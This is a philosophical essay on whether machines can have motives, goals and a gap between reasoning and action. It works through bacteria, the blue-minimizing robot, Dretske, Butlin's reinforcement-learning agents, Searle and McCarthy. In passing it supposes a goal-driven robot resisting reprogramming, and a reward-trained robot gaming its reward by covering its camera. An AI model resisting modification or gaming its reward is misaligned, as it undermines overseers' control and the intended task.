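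Cognition in this sense need not involve motives. On a University of Groningen page, Keijzer distinguishes agency from "animality", his term for the sensorimotor organisation found in acting animals, and says that agency is extremely difficult to tie to specific kinds of systems. In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) separate regulation from purpose, preferring to see intelligence itself as "embodied non-purposeful good regulation".

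The philosopher Jerry Fodor set a much higher standard in *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986). A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, responds to properties that figure in laws of nature, such as the intensity of light. People also respond to properties that figure in no such law, such as being a crumpled shirt. There can be no simple detector for crumpled shirts, so we have to infer that something is one from its other properties, and Fodor thought this inference requires mental representation.

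*E. coli* seems to fail Fodor's test. Its receptors bind molecules of particular shapes, and Adler's mutants show that the cell responds to galactose as a chemical and not as food. *A. brasilense* comes a little closer to passing, because it is more strongly attracted to chemicals that better support its growth. But the cell can do this by responding to its own energy production, without working out that something is food.

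Fodor's test is stricter than T2 requires. The methyl groups in *E. coli* plausibly represent the recent concentration, because they vary with it, the cell's machinery uses them for comparison, and a damaged enzyme would leave the wrong number of them. Natural selection gave them the kind of function Bechtel asks for, whereas the governor's arms got theirs from people who wanted steady engines. The bacterium is therefore a better example than the governor of a representation that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

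It is harder to find a belief joined to a goal. In the *E. coli* that Adler described, a rise in galactose simply makes tumbles rarer, and no separate state serves as the goal. In *A. brasilense*, a chemical signal and the cell's energy supply jointly affect its behavior, and either can vary while the other stays the same. This is at least the right structure, though it is far from a person who believes there is bread in the cupboard and wants to eat.

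### A machine with something to lose

Need alone does not produce a goal. A candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and it needs wax and air to keep burning. It has the three features that Egbert and colleagues consider essential to metabolism: a flow of matter, a flow of energy, and an organisation that ceases to exist if supplies run out for long enough. Yet few people would say that wax is the flame's goal, since the flame does nothing different when the wax runs low. The homeostat does change its behaviour when something goes wrong, but it needs nothing from the result. Jonas's argument is most convincing for something that both needs a supply and regulates its behaviour to get it.

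Engineers might be able to build such a thing. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots with soft bodies that can be harmed, sensors that monitor the body's condition, and a controller that must keep that condition within survivable limits. They wanted the robots to be vulnerable so that events could be good or bad for them, and thought this might lead to something like feeling.

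In 2022, Man, Damasio and the computer scientist Hartmut Neven described a neural network that classified images, and whose classifications could alter how quickly its own artificial neurons learned. They reported that it performed better than an ordinary network when the relation between images and labels changed. The result is useful, but the network's "need" consists of numbers that a programmer can reset. The same is true of the simulated cell of Egbert and colleagues. If its catalyst runs out, the computer running the simulation is unharmed.

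A better test would be a physical robot that has to find its own charger and patch its own skin. If a technician crossed its wires so that it avoided chargers, its battery would run down and it would stop, regardless of what anyone wanted. The homeostat's relay, by contrast, can work the other way round without harming the machine. The robot can keep looking for power only if it finds some, so it meets at least part of Jonas's demand.

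Jonas could reply that the robot only stops, whereas a starved bacterium dies. Someone could recharge the robot a year later and find it much as it was. But laboratories freeze *E. coli* for years and then revive it, so an organism can also stop without dying. The more important difference is that the bacterium continually makes its own parts while it is running, whereas the robot's parts come from a factory.

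Bishop and Nasuto think this difference is decisive. They call a robot "tin-can" if engineers made its materials, sensors and controller and assembled them from outside. Such a robot, they say, has no stake in what happens to it, however elaborate its behaviour. A system would have a stake only if its own activity produced and sustained its materials, control processes and structure. The charging robot fails this test, even with its patched skin. But Bishop and Nasuto do not rule out artificial consciousness, and a machine that really produced and maintained itself might pass.

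They support their view with a mobile robot that Nasuto and colleagues built, controlled by a culture of living rat neurons. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors, but the system showed no sign of agency or understanding of its own. Bishop and Nasuto attribute this to the lack of a whole organism's metabolic organisation. The experiment does show that adding living, metabolising tissue to a machine is not enough. But the culture also lacked most of a rat's brain, its hormones and its body, so we cannot tell from the result which of these matters.

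Bishop and Nasuto are mainly concerned with consciousness, which a motive may not require. The energy supply of *A. brasilense* is a fair candidate for a motive, since it helps to explain what the cell does and the cell cannot live without it. The charging robot's battery level is a candidate for much the same reasons. A motive must favour an outcome, and whether either state does so depends on whether continuing to exist is good for the cell or the robot.

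Jonas's objection that a machine is equally "satisfied" whether it hits or misses also applies to the bacterium. A starving cell's reactions follow from its chemistry as strictly as a machine's movements follow from its construction, and the cell dies. Jonas needs a further premise to call this death bad for the cell, and not just what happens next. He could say that even a bacterium has some faint experience of need, but nobody knows how to test this. He could instead appeal to natural selection, which explains why cells have mechanisms that keep them alive. However, selection favours leaving descendants, which can conflict with survival. A Pacific salmon has a clear goal when it swims upstream to spawn, but it dies soon afterwards, so the need to stay alive does not explain that goal.

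## A robot that shoots blue objects: is a program a motive?

According to G2, a machine's program is its motive, whether or not the machine needs anything. A thought experiment by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tests this well, because the machine in it is little more than its program. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. The robot moves forward a set distance, sweeps the camera around and measures the colours in the image. If the blue in some area passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at that area and moves on.

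Surgeons might use this robot to destroy cancer cells marked with blue dye, or a security agency might send it after terrorists in blue uniforms. Alexander argues that the robot does not have the goal of getting rid of blue things, although most people who watched it would say it did, and that the mistake began when we called it a blue-minimiser.

### The hologram and the lens

Suppose a grey projector casts a blue hologram into the middle of a room. Every time the robot enters the room, it fires at the hologram to no effect and ignores the projector. Something that wanted less blue in the world, and knew how holograms work, would shoot the projector instead.

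Suppose somebody fits the robot's camera with a lens that makes yellow things look blue and blue things look yellow. The robot fires at yellow things and leaves blue ones alone. It doesn't resist the lens or correct for it. Alexander also gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence, which can observe what the robot does but cannot read its code. The module might notice the colour swap and be horrified that the robot was sparing blue objects, but the laser would keep firing at yellow ones.

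We could rescue the goal by rewriting it as "reduce whatever looks blue through the present camera, except holograms". Alexander compares this to overfitting, or bending a curve through every data point. The revised goal only repeats what the program does, and doesn't help us predict anything new. He concludes that the robot is a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The security agency had a goal, but whoever wrote the code didn't put that goal into the robot.

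The description "blue-minimiser" was inaccurate even before anyone fitted the lens. One reader pointed out that white light contains as much blue as blue light does, so a robot that checks only the blue component would also shoot at white walls.

### The reply from control theory

Another reader replied that the robot does have a goal, in the sense that any control system has one. The controlled variable is the number of blue objects, the reference value is zero, and the error is the difference between them. Firing the laser reduces the error. The robot has no further goal of being the best possible destroyer of blue objects, so it need not think of shooting the projector. If it meets a blue object that lasers cannot damage, it is still a control system, but it faces a disturbance it cannot overcome. The reader added that explaining how a goal works does not show that there is no goal, just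 as explaining rainbows does not show that there are no rainbows.

Alexander answered that nothing in the program corresponds to the number of blue objects. He added that a real goal would persist when circumstances changed. A robot that really wanted to kill terrorists would try to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because otherwise more terrorists would survive.

Alexander is right about the number of blue objects, since the robot doesn't count them or compare anything with zero. The amount of blue in its camera image is a better candidate for the controlled variable, but still a loose fit. A thermostat leaves the heat on until the room is warm enough, whereas the robot fires and moves on whether or not the object is still blue. It fires again only if a later sweep catches the same object. So it is doubtful that the robot regulates anything, even in the undemanding sense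 of T1.

The control theorist is right that the lens proves less than Alexander suggests. A person whose glasses secretly inverted colours would also pick the wrong objects, and we would say they had a goal and a false belief. Resistance to tampering is also too strict a test. A fox cannot resist a drug that takes away its hunger, but it still wanted the rabbit before it was drugged. The case against the robot having a motive is that even when the side module has full information about the lens, the robot fires at the same objects.

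The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks we can learn something by treating a thermostat as if it had beliefs and goals. But in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* he also objects to this, because a single mechanism explains all the behaviour that we might explain by a goal. The same is true of the robot. If it instead sometimes fired, sometimes unplugged projectors and sometimes cleaned its lens, the goal of reducing blue would connect behaviours that otherwise had little in common.

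### Three meanings of "programmed thought"

People who say that a machine carries out the thought programmed into it may mean any of three things by "thought". The first is the designer's reasoning, such as "our enemies wear blue, so a machine that fires at blue will hit them". The second is the instructions, which in the robot's case refer to a threshold and a laser but not to enemies. The third is a goal state, a stored description of an outcome that the machine uses to select an action. The robot is a product of the designer's reasoning and contains instructions, but it has no goal state.

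A machine with a goal state could behave in the same way most of the time. Here is a fixed rule like the one in Alexander's robot:

```
repeat:
    image = sweep_camera()
    if image contains blue:
        fire at the blue area
    move forward
```

And here is a program with a stored goal:

```
goal = "no blue objects nearby"
repeat:
    image = sweep_camera()
    beliefs = update(beliefs, image)
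    if beliefs conflict with goal:
        do what beliefs predict will achieve goal
    move forward
```

Both machines fire at ordinary blue objects. The lens might not distinguish them, because the second machine, like the first, will fire at yellow things until something reveals that the colors are inverted, such as its own blue casing looking yellow.

A better test is to change what the laser does. If a technician replaces it with a device that paints things blue, the machine with the fixed rule keeps firing, while the machine with the stored goal stops once it has seen what happens to the objects it hits. *Discovering Agents* bases a formal definition of agency on this kind of test, in which an experimenter changes one variable and checks whether another responds while everything else stays fixed. Here the experimenter changes the effect of firing and checks whether the machine's choice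 to fire changes too.

The test works only if the second machine's beliefs about the laser can change. A reader of Alexander's post imagined a robot that pictures the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and always predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot. It has a goal and makes predictions, but since it can never learn that a prediction was wrong, it behaves exactly like a machine following the fixed rule. We would have to look inside it to find out that it has a goal state.

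G2 therefore looks very different on each reading. The designer's reasoning includes a motive, but it belongs to the designer. The instructions specify what the machine does in each situation without favouring any outcome. A goal state at least ranks outcomes and helps explain why the machine acts, so it is the best candidate for a motive. But many programs have no goal state, so being a program is not enough to make something a motive.

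### Sloman on motives without rewards

A program can also create goals while it runs. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman objected to the common assumption that every motive aims at some expected reward, such as pleasure or relief. He described an alternative that he called architecture-based motivation, in which the way a mind is built can produce a motive directly. A reflex detects a situation and triggers a movement. In Sloman's alternative, a similar mechanism detects a situation and triggers a new goal:

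1. The machine or animal detects a situation of a certain kind.
2. This adds a goal to those it already has.
3. Other mechanisms decide whether to pursue the new goal now, later or not at all.
4. If they select it, the machine or animal looks for a way to achieve it.

An agent can pursue a goal without ever expecting a reward or knowing why the goal is worth having. A toddler who sees a closed box may just want to see inside. Looking into boxes teaches toddlers useful things about the world, which could explain why evolution favoured such curiosity, but the toddler isn't thinking about that.

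We can adapt the blue robot to fit this pattern. When its camera detects blue, it adds the goal "make that object stop being blue" instead of firing. It might then achieve the goal by firing the laser, painting the object or switching off a projector. Blue triggers the goal as rigidly as it used to trigger the laser, but how the robot pursues the goal depends on the information it has.

This helps to separate hunger from the torpedo's distance counter, which changed how the torpedo responded to noise but gave it no outcome to pursue. It also shows that a motive can have a wholly mechanical origin. But on Sloman's account, the program generates the motive and is not identical to it, which is a weaker claim than G2. His account also does not settle whether a goal that a designer arranged for the machine to form is the machine's own.

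### What triggers a movement and what shaped the system

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought the answer depends on how the machine came to be wired as it is. He distinguished the triggering cause of a behaviour, which sets it off, from its structuring cause, which explains why that trigger has that effect. In his example of a computer mouse, from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

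Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, give a more vivid example. You are visiting a friend on a warm day when the garage door opens. The heat has bent the metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit that starts the door's motor. That explains what opened the door, but you would probably still want to know why anyone would connect a thermostat to it. Perhaps opening the door cools the house or lets the dog out, or perhaps somebody did it as a joke.

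For an ordinary thermostat, the structuring explanation is that an engineer connected the strip to the furnace because the strip's bend indicates the temperature. This matters to the explanation only because the engineer knew it and wanted a warm room, so the reasons are the engineer's.

Dretske contrasts this with a rat that learns to press a lever. A light comes on in its cage, and some state of its brain indicates this. At first the state has no effect on whether the rat presses the lever. But the rat gets food when it happens to press while the light is on, and nothing when it presses while the light is off. Gradually the brain state begins to cause pressing because it indicates that the light is on. A state that came and went regardless of the light would not have predicted food. Dretske says the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, and becomes a belief, or at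 least a "proto-belief". The rat's learning connected the state to its movements, without an engineer who had to know what the state indicated.

On his view, people's purposes can give a thermostat's strip the function of indicating the temperature, and so make it a representation. But they do not make what the strip represents the thermostat's own reason for switching on the heat. The same is true of the blue robot, since a programmer's belief about uniforms is why it fires its laser at blue objects.

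Dennett asked why the link has to come from learning, when evolution or design could produce the same one. The better answer is that a learned link depends on what has happened to the learner, and so depends less on what its designer knew. Another answer is that without the requirement too many things would qualify, including thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. This answer is weaker because it relies only on which cases we would like to exclude.

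Copying poses a problem even for this answer. Suppose engineers let one robot learn to press a lever, then copy its settings into a second robot that has never encountered one. The two behave identically from then on. It seems odd that only the first would press the lever for reasons of its own, although one could reply that the second has inherited a link that learning produced. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) raises a related doubt about Dretske's view, and suggests that engineers could preload a machine with states that would become representations once it started to interact with its surroundings.

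Lockery and Stich think Dretske's account fits what biologists know about conditioning but leaves out necessary features of human mental representation. That limits what the account can show about thought, though a machine could still have simple reasons of its own without thinking as people do.

### An agent trained by reward

Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial comes from learning. That no longer looks right, since engineers now build machines that learn most of what they do. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) applies a modified version of Dretske's theory to these machines.

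Butlin begins with AlexNet, an influential program that sorts images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, it assigns a probability to each category, then adjusts its internal connections using the correct label. It develops a pattern of activity that goes with pictures of pandas, and learns to output "panda" when that pattern occurs, partly because the pattern goes with pandas. So it meets Dretske's conditions for action. But Butlin finds it implausible that AlexNet is an agent, since it pursues no goal.

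In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a machine receives a numerical reward after each action, and its action affects what it encounters next. Nobody tells it which action was correct. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will eventually follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action it moves the estimate some way in the direction of the error

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

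where R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot like Alexander's learns in this way. In a room with a blue hologram, it can fire at the hologram, which earns 1 point and ends the attempt, or go through a door, which earns no points. The projector is beyond the door, and destroying it earns 10 points. Let γ be 0.9, and let each update move an estimate halfway toward its target. The robot fires at the hologram on its first attempt and goes through the door on the next three.

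| | Fire at the hologram | Go through the door | Fire at the projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After attempt 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After attempt 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| After attempt 3 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After attempt 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| After long training | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Going through the door never earns a point, but its value rises because it leads to the projector. On attempt 3, the error for the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the door's value rises by half of that, 2.25. The trained robot ignores the hologram and goes for the projector, which Alexander's robot never did.

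Butlin thinks AlexNet lacks this sensitivity to what an action leads to. On his view, an agent must have learned to respond selectively to its inputs. The learning must use information about how the agent's outputs affect its later inputs, and it must work to increase some kind of feedback over a series of actions. The robot in the table qualifies. A system that only learns which of several slot machines pays best does not, because its choices never change the situation it faces. A robot programmed to get through one particular maze doesn't either, because it has learned nothing.

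He also excludes a system that learns to copy the trained robot from a list of situations and correct actions, even if it makes the same choices. It would go through the door because the list gave that as the correct action, and the projector would matter only in compiling the list. But a trained robot whose values engineers then freeze is still an agent, since its choices still result from the right kind of learning.

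### Learned values and predictions

The trained robot still has no stored goal like the one in the pseudocode. Its table records how good it is to go through the door, but not what is on the other side. Daw notes in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search* that an agent can learn whole sequences of actions this way without searching through their consequences.

The difference shows up when the consequences change. Suppose somebody makes the projector laser-proof, so that firing at it earns nothing. With the same settings as before, and starting from the values it had after long training, the robot makes six fruitless trips before the value of the door falls below 1 and it goes back to shooting the hologram. A robot that could predict the results of its actions would stop choosing the door as soon as it learned about the change.

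Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, distinguishes grades of agency. Systems trained by reward meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, but he reserves "action for reasons" for those that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a higher minimum by making the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions the essential property of agency. By that standard, the robot in the table is not an agent.

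There may be no single correct standard. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) argues that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a chosen frame of reference. The frozen robot shows why someone might think so. If we consider only the finished robot, changing the projector never affects its behavior. If we include its training, the change does affect its behavior, because a robot trained with a laser-proof projector would have learned other values. But this doesn't make the answer arbitrary. Alexander's original robot responds to blue in the same way in any frame that excludes its programmer, because nothing that happens to it alters its rule.

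### A reward that somebody else chose

The designer decided that destroying the projector would earn 10 points. One might therefore object that the learned values are only a roundabout way of carrying out the designer's wishes, so the robot has no more of a motive than the thermostat does.

But in Dretske's own example, an experimenter decided that the lever would deliver food when the light was on, and the rat still has its own reasons for pressing it. The rat did not choose to like food either, since that preference evolved by natural selection. If learners could not have their own reasons when their rewards were set from outside, animals and probably people could not have them either.

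The designer's wishes also don't explain some of what such a robot might learn. Suppose it earns points whenever a smaller share of the pixels in its camera image look blue. It may learn to face a white wall or push its camera into the mud. No one wanted or planned this. The robot does it because it earned points when it tried. This learned behavior therefore depends less on the designer than the torpedo's pursuit of a noisemaker does, since engineers built in the torpedo's connection between noise and steering.

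The comparison with the rat is weak in one respect, however. Food worked as a reward because the rat was already hungry and needed to eat, but the robot's points are not good for it in any comparable way. The designer could reverse their sign, as a technician could reverse the homeostat's relay, and the robot would be no worse off. Learning can make a reason for going through the door the robot's own, in Dretske's sense, but it doesn't show that the robot has any stake in the points. Butlin's account does not require such a stake. He treats goals as standards that a history of learning sets for a whole system, and he says explicitly that having one is not the same as having a goal in mind.

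So the designer's choice of reward does not undo the gain, but the gain is mostly in the robot's means. Even that is a serious problem for G2. Two robots can start with the same learning program and the same rule for awarding points. One trains in a building where the projector is behind the left-hand door, and the other in a building where it is behind the right-hand door. When engineers later put both in a third building, one goes left and the other goes right. Both robots have the same program, so it cannot explain the difference.

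## A program that compares its options: is there a gap before it acts?

Unlike the robot that learned to go through a door, which could not predict what was behind it, a route planner estimates how long each route would take before picking one. This seems to contradict G3, the premise that a machine carries out its program with nothing in between, though Searle's gap requires more than a calculation. At least one philosopher also held that reasoning leads straight to action even in people.

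### Aristotle's puppets and Bergson's sleepwalker

In chapter 7 of *De Motu Animalium* (On the Movement of Animals), Aristotle asks why thinking sometimes leads to action and sometimes doesn't. He compares acting to drawing a conclusion about things that never change, except that the two premises lead to an action instead of a further statement. For example, a man who thinks that every man should walk, and that he is a man, walks at once.

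If the action is itself the conclusion, the thinker does not then decide whether to act on it. Aristotle also likens animals to automatic puppets, in which one small movement sets off all the others. He adds two qualifications, but neither puts a decision between the reasoning and the movement. The action follows at once only if nothing prevents or compels the agent, and the parts of animals, unlike those of puppets, expand and contract as they warm and cool.

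But Aristotle's claim covers people, so it cannot show that machines lack a gap that people have. It also concerns only what happens after the reasoning ends. In one of his examples, a man needs a covering, and a cloak is a covering, so he needs a cloak. He must make what he needs, so he must make a cloak. The man takes several steps to reach that conclusion, and Aristotle remarks that we act quickly when we do not calculate. A program that compares ten routes and then sets off immediately fits this account, and the comparison is still an intermediate step.

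The French philosopher Henri Bergson gives a version that applies more directly to machines. In the second chapter of *Creative Evolution* (1907), he says consciousness measures the interval between representation and action. It is intense when someone is deliberating among many possible actions. In automatic action, such as sleepwalking, the act fits its representation so exactly that it leaves no room for consciousness. Consciousness may return if an obstacle interrupts the act. Bergson contrasts this with a falling stone, which has no representation.

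A defender of the second claim could say that a machine is like a permanent sleepwalker, because its program represents an act and running the program performs exactly that act. This fits Alexander's blue-shooting robot fairly well, but it fits a route planner less well, because the planner represents several journeys and makes only one. It would be a stretch to conclude that the planner is conscious, since Bergson was writing about living things and did not think a mechanism could really choose. But his account suggests a useful test, which is whether a machine represents any actions it does not perform.

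### Searle's gap in three places

Searle's gap concerns how deciding and acting seem to the agent. Searle (2010), in *Consciousness and The Problem of Free Will*, finds it in three places:

1. Between reasons and decision. A voter has reasons for and against a candidate, but does not feel that they force the decision.
2. Between the decision and the start of the action. Someone who has decided to get up still has to get up.
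3. Between starting and carrying through. Someone swimming the English Channel has to keep making an effort to reach the other side.

He regards these as parts of one continuous gap. We don't experience it when we act from addiction or compulsion, or when we see something. If we look at a tree in broad daylight, for example, we don't choose what we see.

On Aristotle's account, the woman who stays in bed after her alarm rings either hasn't finished reasoning or has been stopped by something. On Searle's, she can finish reasoning, decide to get up, and still have to act on that decision.

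Searle also thinks the gap affects how we explain actions. "The glass broke because I knocked it off the table" implies that, in the circumstances, the glass had to break. "I voted for her because I wanted better schools" can be a good explanation even though it doesn't imply that I had to vote for her. He concludes that the second explanation must have a different form. According to Philosophy Now, it identifies a self that did something and the reason that self acted on. Searle thinks this self has to be more than a bundle of experiences, because something has to act on the reason.

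### Why a program seems to have no gap

The argument that a program has no gap can be reconstructed as follows:

- There is a gap between two stages only if the first is not causally sufficient for the second.
- In a deterministic program, each state, together with any input, is causally sufficient for the next.
- Therefore a deterministic program has no gap between any two stages.

If the argument works, it applies in all three places. A route planner's estimates determine its choice, its choice determines the first command to the motors, and its state at each later moment determines whether it keeps going. Adding a delay makes no difference, because if the machine waits ten seconds before setting off, a timer determines when it starts.

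However, Searle's definition is about experience, so the first premise does not match it. One stage might be sufficient for the next without seeming so to the agent. Searle (2020) makes this point in *Nörobiyolojide Bir Problem Olarak Özgür İrade*, the Turkish translation of an essay first published in 2001, by imagining that engineers build a conscious robot. The robot experiences the gap when it faces a choice, just as we do, but its hardware is designed so that earlier stages and outside stimuli determine every later stage. He adds that traditional AI already gives us a model of this, in programs that compute answers to the problems they receive as input.

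Searle does not rule out a machine that experiences the gap, but he says that only a conscious agent could have free will, and that the imagined robot's experience of the gap would make no difference to what it did. He also asks how engineers could build a robot with a real gap. Its components would determine its conscious state at each moment, but that state would not determine the next one, because a rational self would decide what to do. He thinks the project sounds unpromising and takes it seriously only because, as far as we can tell from our experience and what we know of the brain, we may be robots of this kind ourselves.

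For an ordinary route planner, we can repair the argument by saying that the planner experiences nothing and so does not experience a gap. Most people would accept that. But the conclusion then depends on the planner's lack of consciousness, not its program. Searle's definition therefore does not support the claim in G1 that machines have no gap because their programs determine what they do.

### McCarthy's simple deterministic free will

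McCarthy thought some deterministic programs do have free will, or at least "imitation free will", as he puts it for readers whose philosophy forbids the real thing. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides a decision into two stages. The first works out the possible actions and their consequences. The second selects the action with the preferred consequences and performs it. For two actions, a₁ and a₂, in situation s, the rule is

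Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and otherwise a₂

where Result(a, s) is the situation that would follow if the agent took action a. In his simplest example, "greedy John" can take an action that leaves him with $2 million or one that leaves him with $1 million. John prefers to be richer, so he takes the first.

The theory of results describes what each possible action would lead to, and the second stage determines which action happens. The situations in the first stage are only approximations. John, for example, does not need a complete description of the world in which he has $2 million.

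McCarthy's test depends on how a system works inside. A tic-tac-toe program has this kind of free will if it considers its possible moves, but not if it looks up every position in a table, even if it always makes the same moves either way. The computer scientist Ken Thompson built chess programs that used such tables for endgames with five or fewer pieces. A table for the full game would be impossibly large, so chess programs have to look ahead.

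McCarthy thinks that almost no animal behaviour shows free will by this standard. A frog that flicks its tongue at a fly probably doesn't compare catching it with leaving it alone. He suggests an experiment to test whether apes compare consequences. An ape moves a lever that pushes a prize to the left or the right, and the prize then bounces off six baffles towards either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two positions, so there are 64 arrangements. If an ape that had trained on 32 of them could handle the other 32 without trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that the ape was predicting the bounces.

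### A delivery robot with two routes

Suppose a hospital robot has to take a parcel to another building. It can go along a corridor or across a courtyard. It predicts how many minutes each route will take and what percentage of its battery it will use, then calculates

cost = minutes + 0.5 × battery

and takes the route with the lower cost.

| Route | Minutes | Battery used | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
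| Corridor | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Courtyard | 4 | 7 | 7.5 |

The robot crosses the courtyard. If it is raining and the robot predicts that the courtyard will take 6 minutes, the penalty for that route rises to 9.5 and the robot takes the corridor. If the weather is dry but a technician changes the 0.5 to 1, the penalty is 10 for the corridor and 11 for the courtyard, so the robot again takes the corridor. Its predictions and its preferences can therefore change separately, and either change can affect what it does. The thermostat had only a simpler version of this structure.

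McCarthy (2000) opens a paper on free will for robots with "I can, but I won't". To find out what a machine can do, he imagines disconnecting its outputs and letting someone outside supply them. If some sequence of outputs would bring about a result, the machine can bring it about. Suppose a technician disconnects the delivery robot's planner and steers it along the corridor by remote control. The parcel arrives in 6 minutes, so the robot can take the corridor. With the planner connected and the weather dry, it won't, because 8 is more than 7.5. The robot could not take a third route through a locked door, because no sequence of motor commands would get it through. A robot that stored these facts could truly report "I can, but I won't" about the corridor and "I can't" about the locked door.

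McCarthy's example is even simpler. Three counters all start at 0. At each step, the second counter adds the first counter's signal and twice the third counter's signal. The first counter signals 2 when it stands at 0, so the second goes to 2 and can never come down. If the first had signalled 1, the second would have gone to 1. So the first counter can put the second at 1 but won't. The third cannot, because the second goes to 2 even if the third signals nothing.

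One could object that this test changes the machine, because with the actual planner, in dry weather, the robot had only one possible route. McCarthy accepts that "can" has narrower senses, depending on where we imagine making the cut. If we cut at a man's joints, he can jump over a building because some sequence of joint movements would get him over it, but if we cut where nerve impulses reach his muscles, he cannot because his muscles are too weak. In the narrowest sense, a man can do only what he actually does, and McCarthy considers a word for that superfluous.

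The wider sense is useful to the robot itself. A program that decides by reasoning has not yet worked out what it will do, so it has to treat each route as available to find out which is better. To leave out the corridor because it was not going to take it, the program would need the result of the comparison before comparing the routes.

### Which kinds of gap the robot has

The delivery robot predicts the results of two journeys and compares them before it moves. This step comes between its goal of delivering the parcel efficiently and its movement, so G3 is false on that reading. But a robot with a table that listed "dry: courtyard" and "rain: corridor" would take the same routes without comparing anything, as long as nobody changed the weighting or the buildings. G3 can therefore be true of one machine and false of another that behaves in the same way.

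The robot does not act against what it judges best, because its rule always selects the route with the better score. If a wheel slips and the robot rolls into the corridor, that is a breakdown. A robot might also save time by repeating last week's choice, and so cross a wet courtyard that a fresh comparison would have ruled out. McCarthy says that practice often works like this in people, replacing comparison with an automatic response. But the robot still would not be acting against its judgement, because it made none that day. For that to happen, one process would have to determine which option is best while another controlled the action. Researchers look for something like this when they test language models for weakness of will.

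The robot lacks Searle's open choice, at least if it experiences nothing. For a short time it has two options and no decision, but this is just an unfinished calculation. McCarthy thinks our feeling of freedom arises in a similar situation. On his account, people can observe the stage of their thinking that sets out the options, and that stage relies on a theory that doesn't settle which option they will take. If he is right, a deterministic system could have the feeling too, provided it could observe that stage in itself and feel anything at all. He says the chess programs of his day had free will but were not conscious of it.

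### Adding a random choice

If the trouble is that the robot's estimates determine its choice, we could try making the choice partly random. For example, the robot could choose the courtyard with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the cost of the corridor minus the cost of the courtyard. In dry weather d is 0.5, so the robot takes the courtyard about 62 per cent of the time and the corridor about 38 per cent.

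Using an ordinary random-number routine to choose doesn't affect the argument, because the routine's starting value determines the whole sequence of numbers. If the robot instead measures the decay of a radioactive sample, then on the standard view of quantum physics, its earlier states are no longer enough to determine its choice. The second premise of the argument against a gap is then false of this robot, but it is hard to believe that measuring the sample makes the robot free.

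Searle rejects the idea too. He says that a free decision is neither determined nor random, and that the agent makes it for reasons. The corridor uses less battery every day, including the days when the robot takes the courtyard. The robot's route varies only because of the radioactive sample, not because an agent acted on one reason instead of another.

The random robot sometimes takes the route it scored as worse, but this is more like a slip than like weakness of will. The woman who stays in bed gives in to temptation because the bed is warm, whereas nothing good about the corridor makes the draw pick it.

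Random choices can still be sensible. A burglar can easily avoid a security robot that patrols at the same times every night, so its designers may have it choose the times at random. That is a good reason to randomize, but it doesn't explain why the robot checked the east gate at two o'clock on Tuesday. McCarthy leaves cases like this out of his simple theory, but says that making the predicted results probabilistic would not change the nature of the free will he describes.

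Searle's position is awkward because he needs some absence of determinism in the brain, and he believes the only established kind is quantum randomness. He replies that what is true of a system's parts need not be true of the whole, so conscious decisions might inherit the lack of sufficient causes from the particles in the brain without inheriting their randomness. The logic is fair, but he doesn't explain what a decision that is neither determined nor random would be like, or how an engineer could give the delivery robot a real gap. Searle calls the idea extremely unlikely and admits that it replaces one mystery with three: free will, consciousness and quantum mechanics.

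### Two meanings of "the gap"

One objection to Searle is that his term "gap" is obscure. He defines the gap by how things seem to us, but elsewhere in the same book, in a passage quoted in *Searle's Rationality in Action* (2014), he says rationality presupposes that there is a gap between an agent's reasons and the decision. Things could seem open to us even if they were not. Searle later distinguishes more clearly between experiencing a gap and there being one. In *Neuroscience, Intentionality and Free Will* (2007), he says the question of free will is whether the gaps we experience reflect a real absence of sufficient causes.

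That helps, but it raises the question of which gap rationality requires. In his best argument, Searle imagines a customer in a restaurant who tells the waiter that he is a determinist and will wait and see what he orders. The customer can make sense of his refusal to choose only by supposing that he refused freely. This shows that people have to treat their options as open when they choose, but Searle concedes that it does not show the options really are open.

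The delivery robot is in a similar position. It cannot avoid choosing by waiting at the fork to see where it goes, because waiting is also one of its options, and it delays the parcel. The robot has to compare the routes even though the result of the comparison is already determined. So the practical need to treat options as open seems to come from deciding by comparison, which a system can do without being conscious and even when prior causes determine the result.

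Others doubt that we experience the gap in the way Searle says. In a comment on the blog post *Free Will from Neurobiology?*, the philosopher Eddy Nahmias calls Searle's account of the experience suspect and says Searle's whole argument might rest on it. One reason to doubt the account is that failing to experience a cause as sufficient is different from experiencing it as insufficient. We do not feel enzymes digesting our dinner, but that is no evidence that the enzymes cannot do it alone. Searle's definition describes only the failure to experience a cause as sufficient, and the conviction that we could have chosen otherwise in exactly the same circumstances goes beyond that.

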